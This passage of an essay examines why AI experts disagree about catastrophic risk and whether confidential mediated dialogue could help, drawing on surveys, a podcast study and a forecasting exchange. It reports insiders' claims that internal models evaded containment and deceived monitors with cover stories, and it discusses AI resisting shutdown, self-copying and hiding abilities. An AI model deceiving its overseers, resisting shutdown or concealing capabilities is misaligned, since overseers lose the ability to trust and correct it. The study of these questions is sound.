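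The long dispute over "gain-of-function" research, in which virologists alter viruses in ways that may make them more dangerous, has gone very differently. The participants at Asilomar broadly agreed on mirror life but reached no consensus on dangerous pathogens, as the virologist Wain-Hobson complains in *Spineless. Again*. He is a committed critic of the research, but the contrast he describes is real. Relman has long criticised this work too, so the field had a respected scientist who was willing to raise the alarm. But laboratories had been doing such experiments since at least 2011, with public money and senior officials' support, and a ban would have stopped work on which some virologists had built their careers. AI companies have far more money and far more people committed to continuing, so a dialogue about AI is likely to meet similar resistance.

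## What surveys say about why AI experts disagree

Biologists changed their minds about mirror bacteria mainly because they learned facts from outside their own fields. If AI experts also disagree because they know different things, a good conversation could do the same for them. But Ines and Martin could have arrived at 0.1% and 30% for at least six reasons, and private talk can't reach all of them:

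| Possible cause | Could talking change it? | Would privacy help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar arguments | Yes | Hardly, because the arguments are in print |
| Different meanings of words | Yes, quickly | No |
| Undisclosed information | Yes, if the person who has it is free to share it | Yes |
| Different starting assumptions | It can bring them to light but may not change them | A little |
| Different values | It can bring them to light but may not change them | A little |
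| Interests or reputation | It can't remove them, but people may speak more freely | Yes |

### Unfamiliar arguments

Many AI researchers may be skeptical of catastrophic AI risk because they have never come across the main arguments for worry. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing a survey to about 1,090 people, 111 of whom responded. Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about two thirds of the respondents were academics. Respondents rated how well they knew certain concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

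One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as its own survival, whatever its main goal is. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe commonly rely on it to explain why a system with no malice might resist being switched off. Yet 63% of the respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and just 21% knew it well or fairly well. Respondents who were more familiar with the concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

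Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger.

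Including safety researchers makes this problem worse. Field recruited most of them through an AI safety fellowship, so they know the jargon from their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were worried. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Judging by the percentages, there were only about eight safety researchers. But if they scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, which seems likely, that alone would produce most of the correlation.

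People can also know an argument without knowing its name. Most respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", but about half agreed with a statement close to its meaning, that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems.

The survey included a small experiment that is better evidence about cause. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Participants then rated the same statements again. They were slightly more worried than before, but chance could explain the change, and none of the warnings clearly raised worry more than the news article did. Only 87 people completed this part, or about 22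 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes. The experiment gives little reason to expect a short text to change views much, but it doesn't show what a long conversation would do.

A mediator would be unlikely to invite the typical respondent to this survey. The more likely invitees are prominent skeptics, who have argued about AI catastrophe for years and know what instrumental convergence is and why they reject it. For the rest of the field, a public lecture on such concepts would be cheaper than a confidential dialogue and would reach more people. Lectures on standard machine learning might also help, since the most worried respondents knew slightly less about it than the others did.

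### Loose words

In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be both overstated and serious. We therefore learn little from hearing that someone is "concerned about catastrophic risk".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found loose wording on both sides. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who is concerned about existential risk, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in one article. Aidan Gomez, who thinks the focus on existential risk is mistaken, has used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. "Long-term risks" is especially confusing because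 many of those who are concerned think the danger is only a few years away. A mediator can deal with most of this by writing down definitions before anyone gives a forecast.

### Causes and forecasts more than values

Differences in values would be harder to overcome. If Ines and Martin disagreed mainly about what matters, they could discuss evidence for three days without narrowing their disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of the dispute in the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests often talk for two or three hours. They first released the study in December 2025, and the current version covers nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026.

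Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's effects on people and society, then broke each argument into premises, including unstated ones. A third model compared their work and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, value judgments and definitions.

Next, the models compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one. This gave 9,182 pairs from different speakers, and in 7,526 of them nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The models looked for the premises that clashed in each of these pairs. If settling one clash would also settle another, they counted only the first as a root of the disagreement. Here is how often each type of premise appeared in the arguments and among the roots:

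| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of roots |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | about 5% | about 4% |

About two thirds of the roots of disagreement were claims about how the world works or what will happen. The guests made many value judgments but seldom disagreed about them, since hardly anyone thinks human extinction would be acceptable.

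The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are an extreme example. According to Field, LeCun puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero and Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Koçak and colleagues traced their disagreement on the podcast to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

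These questions would make a good agenda for a mediated dialogue because each is narrower than the main dispute, though they may still be hard to answer. Researchers could partly test the second by having AI systems defend computer networks against each other, but nobody can run an experiment on the third.

The method does seem able to detect disputes over values. A third of the guests' disagreements about AI companions were about values, such as whether a machine's company is as good as a person's. But that comparison is based on few arguments.

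Podcast guests speak to a large audience, and Koçak and colleagues caution that they studied stated reasoning, which may differ from a speaker's private reasons. An executive who dismisses the danger because regulation would be expensive is unlikely to say so on Fridman's podcast. The models also had to infer the 42.5% of value judgments that speakers had not stated. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked only the extraction of arguments from summaries, not the later comparison between speakers.

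The classification also has no separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge, and this limitation matters more for a dialogue. The models might therefore record the two camps' dispute over track records as a disagreement about a forecast and miss the reason for it. In addition, the study is about what AI will do, and values would probably matter more in a debate about how much to give up for safety.

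### Same news, different conclusions

Different starting assumptions should lead people to draw different conclusions from the same events, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel contains many examples. Murphy and colleagues quote one expert who called the previous three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems within five years. Another expert looked at almost the same period, since the release of ChatGPT, and saw no reason to expect rapid progress.

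Murphy and colleagues asked the panel for ranges as well as best guesses. Across the questions that allowed the comparison, differences between experts made up 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. So even if a mediator brought every expert to the same central forecast, about half of the variation would remain, because each expert would still be uncertain.

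This is fairly encouraging for a mediator. If experts' own ranges are about as wide as the differences between them, many could move towards a colleague's forecast without leaving the range they already thought plausible. But the questions were about things like AI's electricity use and its share of drug sales. Nobody has shown that the same is true of forecasts about catastrophe, and a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% may be far more certain than someone forecasting electricity use.

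The panel's expectations rose overall between summer 2025 and spring 2026, but individual forecasts showed a similar split. On the Forecasting Research Institute's scale for AI's effect on society by 2040, level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast and 15% went up by more than a level. The other 11% went down by more than a level, even though AI had improved quickly in those nine months.

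Some of this movement is surely noise, since people don't answer such a vague question the same way twice. The rest fits Dixit and Weibull's explanation of how the same news can move rational people's views further apart. The gap between the two groups' average forecasts still roughly halved without a mediator, as experts moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Interests on both sides

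People in each camp sometimes suspect the other of ulterior motives. Those concerned about catastrophic risk can point out that AI companies make money only if governments let them keep building. Skeptics reply that talk of extinction also benefits the companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from harms such as biased algorithms and lost privacy. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the skeptics' claim. Many of the people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction don't share the executives' interests, and the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom in investment.

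Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and these were rarely statistically significant. If employers largely determined what people think, the forecasts should have differed more. The result is also some evidence that ordinary company staff had no secret information in 2025 that would have greatly changed the other experts' forecasts. But the heads of the leading AI companies expected much faster progress than the panel did, and they may have known more or had a stronger commercial interest in predicting it.

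On the podcast, by contrast, guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic than other guests, even after Koçak and colleagues accounted for the topic. Self-interest could explain this, but so could career choices, since people who fear AI may prefer not to build it. A confidential dialogue can't change who pays the participants, but it can make it safer for them to disagree with their employers.

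### Private doubts at AI companies

The best recent evidence of private doubts and undisclosed information comes from AI companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe their employers' most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and some feared the executives would put profit before safety.

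OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if that puts it at a disadvantage. In the replies as Mills quotes them, neither company disputes that employees are worried.

The companies' leaders have expressed similar worries under their own names. In September 2026, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X that development is "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already described industry leaders as converging on the view that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk going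 first.

So the employees' general worry is already known, but outsiders mostly can't see the evidence behind it. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote cover stories to deceive the people monitoring them. A detailed account of such a test could change Ines's forecast if she doubts that an AI system could deceive its supervisors.

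A mediator's promise of confidentiality might not be enough to get her that account. It protects an employee from the other participants but doesn't cancel the employee's duty of secrecy to the company. The mediator would need the company's permission to show participants the test results, and the company could then choose which ones they saw.

The doubts may be less widespread than Mills's two dozen sources suggest. These sources are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Mills doesn't report how many employees think the models are under control.

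### What a public letter reveals

The July 2026 employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, gives a broader picture, though of a much milder opinion. A copy of the signatory list from 28 July, the day the letter appeared, has 1,134 entries, of which 267, nearly a quarter, are anonymous. Some of the anonymous signatories may have feared for their careers, but others may just dislike publicity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the letter, so his employees at least had little reason to fear that signing would offend him.

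Some employees went much further than the letter in their public comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. Both wrote under their own names while working for these companies, so fear of speaking out can't be keeping all serious worry private.

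Others who signed were much less alarmed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberately pacing AI could do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concludes from such comments that the signatories don't agree with each other.

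The wording made this possible. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls the wording careful and slightly vague. Nolan also quotes a policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause. Outsiders would have learned much more about what the signatories believe if each had given an anonymous forecast.

For some signatories, the whole point was to be public. Like Schulman, the Google engineer Jeff Klingner wanted common knowledge, shared by people at every company in China and the United States. A confidential meeting could create that only among its participants.

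### The missing evidence about skeptics

No journalist appears to have found a comparable group of two dozen skeptics who privately fear a catastrophe, and no survey appears to have compared what the same skeptics say in public and in private. So the example of Ines secretly moving from 0.1% to 5% remains hypothetical.

Field's survey is weak evidence against the idea that skeptics are hiding their worries. It collected no personal information, so respondents had little reason to hide theirs, and 43% still said that catastrophic risks are overstated. At least some skepticism is evidently sincere. But most of these respondents were not publicly known as skeptics, and people who are would find it hardest to admit a change of mind.

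Social pressure could also discourage people from saying the danger is exaggerated. An employee who thinks so may keep quiet if the company's chief executive and several co-founders have signed a warning. A list of signatories can't show whether this happens, because those who didn't sign include people who disagreed, people who were afraid to sign and people who never opened the email asking them to.

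A researcher could fairly easily test whether well-known skeptics have doubts they don't express publicly. The researcher could ask 40 of them for a forecast to publish under their names and, a few weeks later, for an anonymous one, publishing only the overall distribution. Half of them should give the anonymous forecast first, to allow for news in the meantime. If the two sets of forecasts matched, the skeptics would have little hidden doubt for a confidential dialogue to bring out.

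## The eight-week moderated exchange between AI skeptics and worried experts

Nobody appears to have run that test on well-known skeptics, but the Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to the proposed dialogue. In April and May 2023, it paid 11 AI skeptics and 11 concerned participants to argue with each other for eight weeks with moderators, and collected their forecasts before and after. The method, called adversarial collaboration, is joint research by opponents who agree in advance on what evidence would count, often with a neutral umpire.

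### Opponents who do research together

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to popularise adversarial collaboration. In 2001 he and Ralph Hertwig published joint experiments on a well-known reasoning error, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. After reading about Linda, an outspoken former student activist, many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She cannot be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought clearer wording would remove the error, but Kahneman doubted it. They still interpreted their shared results differently when they finished the paper.

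Adversarial collaborations often end this way. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people who had taken part in 18 such projects, and 29 replied. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their views, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so the overall record is probably worse.

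In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two theories of consciousness. Supporters of both theories had helped design the test. Integrated information theory implies that the back of the brain stays synchronised for as long as a person sees an image. Global neuronal workspace theory implies a burst of activity at the front when the image disappears. Brain recordings from 256 people mostly failed to show either, but the theories' leading supporters did not give them up.

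*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, gives one reason such tests can leave a dispute open. A theory may need extra assumptions before it predicts anything about a particular experiment, so its supporters have little confidence in the prediction and can blame the assumptions if it fails. Researchers who insist on a test for which every theory makes a prediction may also end up testing something peripheral. Ines and Martin would run the same risk if they tried to settle an argument about 2100 with a question that events will answer by 2030.

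### The tournament that changed few minds

The 2023 exchange grew out of the forecasting tournament the institute held in the summer of 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar describes the tournament as a four-stage process. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They were rewarded for persuading others, but at the end the median expert still put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

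Some readers blamed the tournament. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics wasn't enough to absorb them. One participant complained that people posted less as the months went by, and another had not noticed anyone with real expertise in machine learning. The institute designed the follow-up partly to test whether these critics were right.

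### How the exchange worked

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up in detail. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

The institute recruited the skeptics from the tournament. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and they had stood out for careful written reasoning and for being easy to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. To find the worried experts, the institute took recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. It chose 11 people whom it expected to forecast above 10%, but two of them started at 9% and 4%.

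Participants received hourly pay for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics spent longer partly because the institute asked them to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and other material that the funder's staff had recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. Rosenberg and colleagues do not mention a list of skeptical reading for the concerned participants.

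Most of the arguing took place in writing, on an online forum built for the project. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with one person from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for possible cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls, steering the conversation and asking follow-up questions. On the forum, staff opened threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when an exchange became combative. This was closer to facilitation than mediation, since the published account describes no private interviews and no messages carried between the sides.

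Confidentiality applied to little beyond participants' names. Rosenberg and colleagues gave everyone an alias, starting with a letter from A to K for skeptics and from P to Z for the concerned. They put all quotations into American English and removed some identifying details. In the appendix of individual forecasts, they replaced the aliases with numbers so that readers can't easily match a forecast to a speaker. But the institute recorded the calls, and Rosenberg and colleagues quote at length from them and from the forum.

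At least one concerned participant, with the alias Ume, held something back. Ume thought a clever combination of existing methods could lead to superintelligence, but was "not comfortable with speculating in much more detail in a relatively public setting". Ume was probably more afraid of spreading a dangerous idea than of embarrassment, like the biologists who hesitated to publish their warning about mirror bacteria. Ume might have said more under a stricter promise of secrecy.

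### Small changes, and what participants credited

The skeptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between them narrowed by about 20% when measured in percentage points (from 24.9 to 19.9), but by only 8% in log-odds (from 5.81 to 5.34).

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. They gave these reasons:

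| Before | After | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | AI might take control without killing everyone |
| 60% | 30% | The public and leading figures had begun to take the risk seriously |
| 25% | 20% | Reactions in recent months had been more serious than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Humans' record of wiping out related species looked less bleak than expected |
| 21% | 18% | Regulation now seemed likely to reduce the risk |
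| 4% | 2.4% | None given |

The group's median would have stayed at 25% if the participant who began there, in the middle of the group, had not lowered their forecast. That participant attributed the change to reactions outside the project. The three people who pointed to public attention or regulation also account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the six forecasts fell in total.

Discussion may have contributed a little even there. The participant who went from 21% to 18% had left regulation out of the original estimate and said the change came from thinking about it more deeply, which the project may have prompted. The one who went from 65% to 55% credited the forum and the shorter forecasting exercises. But GPT-4 had just come out, and the 2023 statement on extinction appeared as the exchange was ending, so people outside the project had the same reasons to change their minds.

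Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. Their average forecast fell slightly, while the median rose. One skeptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about a period in which AI systems would have growing control over people but not yet be clearly superior. Another, citing the wisdom of crowds, doubled their forecast after noticing that most of the others had given higher ones. People often adjust this way when they see others' forecasts, even if they hear no new arguments.

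The largest genuine change in log-odds came from a skeptic who began at one in 100 million. On a call, this participant asked how likely anyone was to change their forecast over the next seven years, and put their own chance at about 50%, with any change almost certainly upwards. But someone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, because a good forecast already includes what the forecaster expects to learn. The participant eventually settled on one in a million, a hundredfold increase that makes no practical difference, "with frankly very little in the way of logic" behind the last step.

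### They mostly understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. One was that participants had not engaged enough with the other side's arguments. In a survey at the end, they asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side, and the two groups gave very similar answers. Concerned participants knew that skeptics thought it would be hard to kill everybody and distrusted long chains of theory. Skeptics knew that concerned participants saw fast progress, careless companies and no reliable way to give an AI system safe goals.

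This is good evidence that the skeptics had heard the case for worry. It is weaker evidence of full understanding, because the researchers judged the similarity themselves and did not ask participants whether the other side had described them fairly. Some participants complained of misunderstandings. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied.

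Participants also learned about the wording of the main question. To count as an existential catastrophe without extinction, a collapse had to leave fewer than a million people, or a world economy smaller than a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. One skeptic at first dismissed this possibility because of the million-year requirement, but raised the forecast after realising that a collapse this century would count if it led to extinction later. The same skeptic lowered it again after working out, while preparing for a call, that so small an economy would probably mean at least 85% of the population had died. A mediator could have explained both points to everyone on the first morning.

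### The search for a crux

The two sides might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. If so, some question about the next few years should be a crux. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible questions. The institute developed 33 of them for forecasts that took about ten minutes, and four for forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each participant must think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

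For most pairs of opponents, no question did much to narrow their disagreement. The best question was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar project would conclude that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade attempts to shut them down outside a controlled setting. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

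Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, show how the calculation works. Rosenberg and colleagues chose them because they are near the middle of the 121 possible pairs on this question:

| | Now | If METR finds the abilities | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's forecast of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's forecast of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
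| Gap in log-odds | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.81 |
| Disagreement score | 1.13 | 1.60 | 0.92 |

The disagreement score comes from information theory. For two people forecasting one event, it is the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log-odds, so Blake and Yael's current score is 0.227 × 5.00, or 1.13. Blake gives METR's finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. Averaging their log-odds gives a joint estimate of 22%. Their expected score after the question resolves is therefore 0.22 × 1.60 + 0.78 × 0.92, or 1.07, about 5% lower than today.

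This was the best crux that 22 people found in eight weeks. In percentage points alone, the expected gap falls from 22.7 to 21.7, also a little under 5%. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, apparently because they apply the 5% from the score to the original gap.) In log-odds, the gap falls by less than 2%.

This crux would bring Blake and Yael closer only if years pass and METR finds nothing, which would make Yael less worried. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, their forecasts will end up further apart in percentage points, because Yael's will rise much more than Blake's.

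Some skeptics would move much further than Blake. Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, because a self-copying AI "virus" by 2030 would make the following 70 years look much more dangerous. The concerned participants disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Ume's forecast would fall from 60% to 3%, because Ume thought a dangerous system clever enough to pass the test would probably hide its abilities, so one that displayed them would most likely be on humanity's side.

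The question of whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 divided people in the same way. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Skeptics and concerned participants were each split among themselves. Vincent, who was concerned, thought that AI powerful enough to cause the growth would also be dangerous. Stella, also concerned, pointed out that the question excluded production by AI systems outside human control, so a yes would mean that people had stayed in charge. Both arguments are sensible, and a mediator who asked only how likely the growth was would have missed them.

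### Waiting for one's own side

For each group, the most informative question about the period up to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk at 5% or more. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to the question about safety researchers to widen the gap between a typical skeptic and concerned participant by about 10%.

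Rosenberg and colleagues think participants reasoned that if people they trusted changed their minds, those people must have seen good evidence. This is a problem for a confidential dialogue. A leading skeptic who moved from 0.1% to 5% could influence many other skeptics, but only if they heard about it, and a strict promise of secrecy would prevent that.

People's predictions about what would change their minds may not be reliable either. In a quick forecast, the median concerned participant gave a 37% risk of existential catastrophe if AI systems first caused one disaster and then a larger one by 2030. When the institute asked about nearly the same events and allowed an hour for the forecast, the figure fell to 17%. Concerned participants also expected particular policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several became less worried during the project because politicians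 had begun to take notice. Stated cruxes are therefore useful topics for discussion, but people may not change their forecasts as they predicted once those cruxes are resolved.

### A century or a thousand years

There is better evidence for a third explanation, that the two sides expected similar things at different times. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

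At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes. These were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in human well-being, whether AI systems caused them or people misused AI to do so. The median answers were:

| When one of these happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
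| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the worried experts put the total risk at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. (The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, but medians of separate questions don't have to add up to the median for the total.) A skeptic who gives these answers still takes the risk from AI seriously. Gus, one of the skeptics, said that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that the policy response to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should be the same as to a 25% chance.

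The agreement is less impressive than it looks, though, because the longer period and longer list of outcomes let very different forecasts produce similar totals. Someone who fears a surveillance state in 2700 agrees on little with someone who fears extinction in 2045. On the narrower question of whether a powerful AI will intentionally cause extinction by 2100, the medians were 0.02% for the skeptics and 12% for the worried experts. Nobody has shown skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, as many participants admitted. The survey is most useful for helping a mediator decide what to explore, in particular why the skeptics expect delays. They mentioned the slow spread of new technology, the difficulty of building capable robots, and a 20% chance that people develop powerful AI but don't deploy it widely.

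### Steps to disaster and steps to safety

The last explanation was that the two sides reason differently about the world in general. According to Teshi, a concerned participant, skeptics assume things will go well unless a series of events all go wrong, while the concerned assume things will go badly unless a series of events all go right.

Suppose Ines lists four things that would all have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and gives each a 20% chance if the earlier ones have happened. Multiplied together, these give a 0.16% chance of catastrophe. Martin lists three things that would all have to go right to avoid one, and gives each an 80% chance. Multiplied together, these give a 51% chance that all goes well, so he puts the risk at 49%. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and neither chose an extreme number for any step. Much of their disagreement comes from which outcome they treat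 as the default, and they might never notice this if they argued only about individual steps.

Each side's default depends on what it compares AI with. Skeptics in the exchange tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, and concerned participants from how badly other species have done since humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves. More information may not settle a disagreement this deep, but a mediator could ask both sides to work through the problem from the other's default and explain why their two answers differ.

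### What events have settled since

METR's question stays open until the end of 2030, and the evidence by late 2026 brings it closer to a yes without clearly settling it. The unnamed Anthropic and OpenAI employees whom Mills interviewed described internal models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. If they are right, escape from human control is much less hypothetical than it was in 2023. But the answer is yes only if an evaluator establishes all three abilities in real or near-real conditions. The employees' account isn't such a finding, and it doesn't show that a model could copy itself and cover its own costs.

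The institute doesn't appear to have published new forecasts from the 22 participants, so it isn't known whether their views have moved as they predicted. Superforecasters on its expert panel now expect AI to have a larger effect on society than they did in 2025, but that effect could be good or bad.

Another of the 2023 questions asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize Problems. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. The question clearly resolved in 2026, when an OpenAI model solved Navier–Stokes. But participants had said in advance that such an event would hardly change their forecasts of catastrophe, so even a major advance can leave the disagreement almost as wide as before. The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved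 such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's was slightly lower if it did.

Neither side has a much better forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress on at least one important question. The experts had expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The experts were closer, which slightly favours them. But the tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and accuracy over three years may be weak evidence of who is right about 2100.

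### How far to trust the result

The exchange had no control group, so it is hard to attribute the small narrowing to the discussion. This matters less for the main finding, that the two sides stayed far apart, unless outside events offset a larger narrowing caused by the discussion. The news made some participants less worried, but nobody reported that it had widened the gap.

People recruited for their extreme forecasts tend to give more moderate ones when asked again, which can look like a narrowing of disagreement. The institute partly avoided this problem by choosing the skeptics by their 2022 forecasts and then asking all participants for a new forecast at the start of the exchange. Most of the drift towards the middle should therefore have happened before the measurements began. The institute also chose people who were easy to work with, which should have made agreement more likely,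 but they still didn't agree.

A more serious limitation is that the groups differed in profession as well as opinion. Most skeptics were generalist forecasters, while all the concerned participants were specialists. The exchange therefore can't show what would happen between two groups of AI scientists, who would have more technical knowledge in common and more reputation at stake.

The unequal effort is harder to interpret. The skeptics worked more than twice as long and read the other side's case, but the concerned group moved more in percentage points. If the institute had asked the concerned group to spend 50 more hours reading the best skeptical work, they might have moved further, or they might have been familiar with it already.

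Open Philanthropy's part in the project would worry many skeptics. It paid for the project, recommended participants and reading, and supplied the judges. A catastrophe would count as caused by AI only if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy's researchers thought so. The choice of judges probably had little effect on anybody's forecast, because half of the panel would be researchers who work on global health and the main question won't resolve for decades. If the funder's influence had biased the results towards worry, the skeptics should also have moved more than they did. A future organiser could still easily avoid the suspicion by taking money from both sides and letting each choose half of the reading and half of the judges.

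The exchange is least informative about confidentiality, because all participants worked under similar conditions and private discussion can't be compared with public discussion. Staff could replay the calls, and everyone knew that a report would follow. Most of the skeptics were forecasters who hadn't built public careers on dismissing AI risk, so they could revise their forecasts without upsetting an employer or an audience. Stricter secrecy would probably have changed little for them, though it might matter more for a famous skeptic. The result is stronger evidence against the hope that time, goodwill and a good moderator are enough to bring sincere opponents to agreement than it is against confidentiality.

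### One hour at Harvard

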